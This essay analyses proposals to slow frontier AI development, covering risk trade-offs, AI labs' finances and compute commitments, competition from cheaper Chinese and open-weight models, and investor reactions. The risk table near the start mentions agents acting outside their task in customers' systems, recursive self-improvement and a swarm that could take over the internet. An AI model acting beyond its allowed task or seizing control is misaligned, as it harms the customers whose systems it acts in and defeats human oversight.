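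The table below shows which of the main risks each slowdown would reduce over the next year or two. "Slower adoption" means slower adoption by law-abiding organisations.

| | Slower adoption would reduce it | Slower adoption would not reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Slower frontier would reduce it | Stronger agents acting outside their task in customers' systems; job losses caused by stronger agents | Recursive self-improvement; attacks by unreleased models; new kinds of fraud and cyberattack |
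| Slower frontier would not reduce it | Reliance on existing models in critical systems; mistakes by existing agents with too many permissions | Fraud with existing models; misuse of open-weight models that people have already downloaded |

Both of Amodei's worries belong mainly in the upper right, where Mikhailov's gap is real. Slowing capability development could reduce those risks while businesses kept adopting AI. But the labs would have to use the extra time to make their models safer, or the same dangers would arrive later. Amodei thinks the labs can now use the time that way, because current models give safety researchers so much to learn from.

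A capability slowdown would not address the risks in the lower left if adoption continued as before. Testing, permissions and rules for deployers are better suited to those risks than slower adoption, which would also deprive firms of the benefits of AI.

The table doesn't show how serious each risk is. Bengio and colleagues point out that some AI risks already cause documented harm, while others are more uncertain but could be severe. Fraud and false reports are in the first group. A swarm that could take over the internet would be in the second, and it could do more damage in a week than thousands of false reports like the police tip.

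### From frontier models to cheap ones

The risks of today's frontier models also spread over time, because cheap models eventually gain the same abilities. In April 2026 Anthropic refused to release Mythos to the public until it had safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). The model could find tens of thousands of software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them. Five months later OpenAI put Astra on general sale, with limits on its hacking abilities. If prices keep falling as they have since GPT-4, comparable abilities will become cheap within a few years, and makers of open-weight models may offer them with no safeguards or with safeguards that users can remove.

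A slower frontier could therefore delay some dangers of widespread use, though it depends on what other developers do. Suppose the best models will have some dangerous ability in 12 months, and cheap open-weight models a year after that:

| | Frontier models have the ability after | Cheap models have it after |
|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 12 months | 24 months |
| Frontier at half pace, cheap models stay a year behind | 24 months | 36 months |
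| Frontier at half pace, cheap models improve as before | 24 months | 24 months |

If frontier labs delay a dangerous ability by a year and the makers of cheap models stay a year behind them, everyone gets an extra year to prepare. If those makers keep improving at their old pace, the ability becomes cheap as soon as it would have without the slowdown, and defenders would lose the year between its first appearance in a frontier lab and its spread to everyone else. Kejriwal means something like this when he says that slowing a few leading firms "will not stop progress globally".

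A slowdown at American labs would probably slow Chinese labs somewhat, since they rely partly on distilling American models. But it couldn't delay abilities that cheap models already have, including some that fraudsters use against banks.

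## Would the AI companies gain or lose by slowing down?

If customers would hardly notice a slower frontier, the labs could spend less on research and keep selling the models they have. Mikhailov suspects that this is part of a slowdown's appeal. She told PYMNTS that the labs would make more money by selling their existing models, because training frontier models costs billions of dollars and most business customers don't come close to using their capacity. That matters to a company about to list its shares, because investors will study its profits. Mikhailov also expects a slowdown to lead to regulation that would hit open-weight and Chinese models, which undercut the labs' prices.

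Others had similar suspicions. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to list its shares. Albergotti's *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (2026) suggested that spending billions on a race to build the most capable models may not be the best sales pitch. Customers had begun to complain about their bills. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites a survey by the consultancy Bain in which 40 per cent of nearly 1,000 companies said AI had cut their costs by less than 10 per cent.

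Thompson believes Amodei's concern about safety is sincere, but thinks pacing would also solve several business problems for the labs. He calls these problems overhangs, meaning gaps that opened because models improved so quickly and that would shrink if they improved more slowly. He begins with the capability overhang. In recent months he has started several software projects with coding agents and finished only a few, though the possibilities seem endless to him. A lab earns nothing from projects its customers haven't got round to. With more time, customers would find more work for models the lab has already paid to train.

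Thompson himself doubts that a model and its harness must come from the same company, which weakens this argument. If any good harness works with any good model, a lab needs a better model to keep its customers, so it would lose more by slowing down.

### Savings and commitments

Slowing down might be tempting for AI companies because it could reduce their computing costs. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Josh You estimates that its compute cost nearly $10 billion that quarter. If two thirds of that went to research and internal use, as in the first half of the year, cutting this spending by a tenth would have saved about $650 million and turned the loss into a small profit.

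But Anthropic could not have saved that money quickly. According to its November filing, it has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is about 13 years' revenue at the third-quarter rate. A lab that has promised to pay for chips must pay even if they sit idle, but it can use them to serve customers. In the first half of the year, Anthropic earned more than six dollars for every dollar of compute it used to serve paying customers. At that rate, $650 million worth of research chips could bring in about $4 billion a quarter, if customers wanted that much more at current prices.

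So the commitments favour slowing down a little for a while, but racing over several years, because Anthropic must pay for the chips whether or not its revenue grows. Not Boring's *Of Miracles and Moats* imagines a future in which competition slows that growth just enough for the commitments to force Anthropic to sell itself to Amazon or Apple. PitchBook (2026), which analyses private companies, calculated that Anthropic's earlier valuation of $965 billion required revenue of $345 to $450 billion in 2030. To reach that from $17 billion a quarter, revenue would have to grow by roughly 50 to 60 per cent a year. Customers still learning to use today's models might supply that growth for a year or two, but four years of it would almost certainly require them to give AI work that today's models can't do.

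### Would the market slow the labs anyway?

Selland expects the labs to slow to the pace the market can absorb, without any agreement. He considers much of the alarm about recursive self-improvement hyperbole, but says labs are obligated to slow down if they truly believe they should.

His reasoning would suit a monopolist. But at least two companies set the pace, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), and each can take customers from the other. In an invented example, two labs share a market in which customers spend 100 in total, however good the models are. Training a new model costs 10. A lab that trains one while its rival doesn't takes 30 of the rival's sales. The table shows what a lab has left after paying for training:

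| | Rival trains a new model | Rival does not |
|---|---|---|
| Lab trains a new model | 40 | 70 |
| Lab does not | 20 | 50 |

Each lab earns more by training, whatever its rival does. Both therefore train and earn 40 each, though each would earn 50 if neither trained. They race even though the market absorbs nothing extra.

Recent events also count against Selland. Anthropic's progress sped up even though firms' spending on tokens stalled in August and September. And a lab can get value from a model it doesn't sell, as Anthropic did from Model 2.

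### What a motive can prove

The example shows why a lab might ask for an agreement instead of stopping alone. A lab that cared only about profit would want an agreement, since both labs would keep 50, and so would a lab that cared about safety and feared being overtaken. Asking for coordination is therefore poor evidence of either motive.

Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) remarks that in any other industry, people would call it a cartel if three fierce competitors agreed on the same day to regulate how fast their products improve. But the article takes the first of Amodei's three steps, letting in outside evaluators, more seriously than the other two. That promise is credible because a lab that keeps it spends money and gives up confidentiality and freedom of action, whereas common limits would also restrain its competitors.

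Outside evaluation costs Anthropic little money. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator, which is about 0.3 per cent of its current revenue. The article also questions the independence of the evaluator METR, because one of its funders is Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic. Anthropic risks more from what evaluators might find and publish than from paying them.

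Executives' reactions also seem partly motivated by commercial interests. The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia resisted the call. Nvidia sells the chips labs use to compete, and Meta has never led the field. But Musk supported the call, even though his xAI was also behind and had more to gain from catching up.

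Alberto, of the newsletter *The Algorithmic Bridge*, argues that needing to satisfy investors doesn't stop Amodei from caring about other things. Amodei was calling for safety regulation long before he had the power to shape it. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is less generous and says Anthropic only sometimes does the right thing when it would lose by doing so.

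The labs may profit if people believe their models are dangerous, but the models could still be dangerous. The profit motive is a good reason to have the labs' evidence checked, preferably by people they don't pay.

In her charge about the labs' motive, Mikhailov assumes that customers would keep buying during a slowdown, so the charge can't also be evidence that they would. If they bought less, slowing down would cost the labs money, and their call for it would look more sincere.

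### How soon would cheaper models catch up?

A lab that stopped improving could charge high prices only until cheaper models became as good. ChinaTalk cites Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. It suggests adding about two months, because American labs often hold their best models back for longer before release. For open-weight models, the best of which are mostly Chinese, Pultz's *Where AI Compute Goes When the Models Stop Getting Better* cites a shorter Epoch estimate of roughly four months. The two estimates cover different sets of models, but by either one, frontier models that stopped improving would have cheap competition within a year.

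If American labs halved their pace and their followers kept theirs, the followers would take 8 to 14 months to close a lead of 4 to 7 months. But the followers would probably slow too, since ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese labs would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American labs so closely.

Narayanan and Kapur expect competition to push the price of inference towards its marginal cost, the cost of producing one more token, because the leading models are already very similar. A slowdown would make them more similar. According to The Brussels Times, GPT-5.5 costs $5 per million input tokens and DeepSeek's V4 Flash costs 14 cents. Few customers would pay about 36 times as much for GPT-5.5 if it were no better.

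Many OpenRouter users have already moved away from American models. The Brussels Times reports that American models' share of tokens there fell from about 70 per cent to about 30 per cent in a year. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that four of the six most-used models there in April 2026 were Chinese. But American models may still receive most of the spending. If every American token cost $5 per million and every other token 14 cents, American models would receive 94 per cent of the spending with 30 per cent of the tokens. The true share must be lower, because American labs also sell cheap models.

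American businesses have moved much less. Econ Lab's *4 charts on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026), from Ramp's economists, counts firms that pay for model-serving platforms, which offer hundreds of models, including open-weight and Chinese ones. In June 2026, 5.8 per cent of firms that spent money on AI used such a platform, up from 4.5 per cent in January. Of the firms using these platforms, 96.4 per cent also paid OpenAI or Anthropic.

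This measure can overcount, because a firm may use a platform only for American models, and it can undercount, because it misses firms that run open-weight models on their own servers or use them through another company's software. Still, it suggests that cheap models mostly add to what firms buy from the big labs.

That might change if the American lead disappeared. Firms that use the platforms spend a median of $248 per employee a month on AI, about 23 times as much as the typical firm that pays for AI. These valuable customers can already buy the alternatives, so they could leave faster than anyone else.

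Thompson argued in July that American labs needn't panic about Chinese models. He thought the American labs' costs for frontier-quality work were probably among the lowest, and that users tend to stay with the coding tool they start with. SoylentNews quotes a rebuttal of both points, and a commenter there who uses three coding tools thinks people stay because the tools hardly differ. If so, habit would protect a lab only while its model was about as good as the others.

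### One lab, one country or everyone

Adoption could continue under any of three slowdowns, but different companies would supply it:

| Who slows down | Where customers would probably go | How long the slower labs could charge more |
|---|---|---|
| One American lab | To other American labs | Weeks or months |
| All American labs | Most stay at first; more move to Chinese and other open-weight models later | Until cheap models catch up |
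| Labs in all countries | Most stay | Longest, though open-weight models already published remain available |

If one lab slows down, its customers can switch to other American models. Anthropic won most of the new business within a few months of releasing Opus 4.5, and a lab that fell behind could lose business just as quickly. Rodriguez argues that every week a company holds back, its rivals can win customers, investors and the best researchers. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety rules have allowed it to relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protection.

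Short delays, however, seem to do companies little harm. OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks in 2026 because Astra was so good at hacking, and Astra still sold well as soon as it came out. A slowdown at one lab would barely slow overall adoption, unless only that lab's models could do some valuable kind of work.

Jiang told PYMNTS that pulling back would give an advantage to whoever continues, an objection that applies to a whole country as well as to one lab. She also asked who wins if advancing AI destroys value faster than it creates it, which is a fair question for the companies that continue.

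Her first point resembles a scenario in Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025). In that scenario, Western labs retreat to premium customers and government contracts after a financial crash, and Chinese suppliers win developing countries and other neglected markets with cheaper models. A slowdown in America could have a similar result without a crash. An office in Nairobi, for example, might adopt AI as fast as before but buy it from a Chinese company.

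ChinaTalk thinks a slowdown limited to American labs would shrink the American lead but probably not erase it. The American labs would lose some revenue, but it wouldn't necessarily go to Chinese labs, which are short of computing power and so struggle to serve many users. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*. An American hosting company can also run a Chinese open-weight model on its own servers and keep most of what customers pay.

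A worldwide slowdown would protect the leading labs best, because no competitor could catch up by refusing to slow down. Mikhailov's charge is therefore most convincing for a worldwide slowdown, which is also the hardest kind to arrange.

Neither the American nor the Chinese government wants a slowdown. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express reports that President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. In response, the newspaper cites the economist George Stigler, who argued some fifty years ago that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit. China's Foreign Ministry dismissed Amodei's essay as fearmongering, and the state-run Global Times called it a Cold War playbook. According to The Brussels Times, China has good reasons to refuse, because it is narrowing the gap with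 America and adding power stations much faster, so a slowdown now would stop it just as its advantages were growing.

Amodei replies that coordinated pacing would give labs the time they need without sacrificing their commercial advantage or America's lead. He would pair it with tighter controls on chip exports and measures against distillation, so that Chinese labs couldn't use the time to catch up.

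The New Indian Express sees a tension in asking America both to slow down and to widen its lead. It cites a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute of a race between two players. In one of the model's four outcomes, called Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to overtake it. The laggard stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, and cutting its supply of chips doesn't have that effect. Export controls might therefore preserve the lead, as Amodei hopes, but they would give China little reason to join a slowdown. ChinaTalk's figures suggest America could keep its lead through a modest slowdown without China, though perhaps not through the two years Amodei would like.

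### What investors made of it

Amodei's September call did not obviously frighten investors. Outlook India found no evidence that month that it had damaged their confidence, or that he had timed it for the stock listing. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advised investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow releases or limit what Anthropic earns from its most capable models. The company's prospectus similarly warns that safety measures may slow capability gains relative to competitors and affect revenue growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Investors still bought $81 billion of Anthropic shares in November, the largest initial offering on record.

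On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to work such as alignment and security. Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 per cent that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

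*Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), a German guide for investors, lists other reasons for the rise: rumours of strong revenue in November, reports of an upcoming announcement about encryption, and the shares joining MSCI's global indices that evening, which gives funds that track those indices a reason to buy. The prospectus had also disclosed a training delay of more than a month, to protect the model against theft. If that was the same delay, investors had known about most of it for at least 11 days. The rise is fair evidence that a six-week delay didn't alarm investors, but it doesn't show that they like slowdowns, and we can't infer from it how they would react to one of a year or two.

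### From slower growth to scarcer chips

A long slowdown could affect existing users by reducing investment, even if they never wanted a newer model. If investors expected AI revenue to grow more slowly, they would lend less or charge higher rates. Cloud companies and labs would then build fewer data centres, and a year or two later there would be less capacity to run any model. The National accepts that the labs' prospects support the stock market and a lot of construction. It still expects a slowdown to leave the AI economy intact because firms would get more value from existing models, but that depends on investors waiting for those gains.

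The big technology companies showed little sign of cutting back this autumn. Westenberg reports in *Is Compute the New Oil?* that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent $208.7 billion in the third quarter, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. Strong demand kept capacity tight, and between August and October Amazon raised the hourly price of using an Nvidia H100 chip by 15 per cent in one of its services.

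Borrowing has become more expensive for AI companies. The Brussels Times reports that AI-linked debt carries about 1.15 percentage points more interest than the safest bonds, compared with 0.78 for similar companies in general. On a $1 billion loan, the difference is $3.7 million a year. The large cloud companies had issued more than $350 billion of bonds in 2026, and that much borrowing may have raised rates even if investors didn't fear a slowdown.

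AI companies could build less computing capacity without leaving less for customers, because a slowdown would also reduce the need for research chips. Suppose a lab planned to expand from 100 units of compute to 150 and give customers a third, or 50, but cautious investors limit it to 125. If customers still get a third, they have about 42 units, 17 per cent less than planned, and the lab will probably raise prices or ration use. Giving them the full 50 would leave its researchers 75 units instead of the planned 100. A lab that had slowed its research could spare those 25 units, but one that was still racing would be more likely to keep them for research and leave customers with less.
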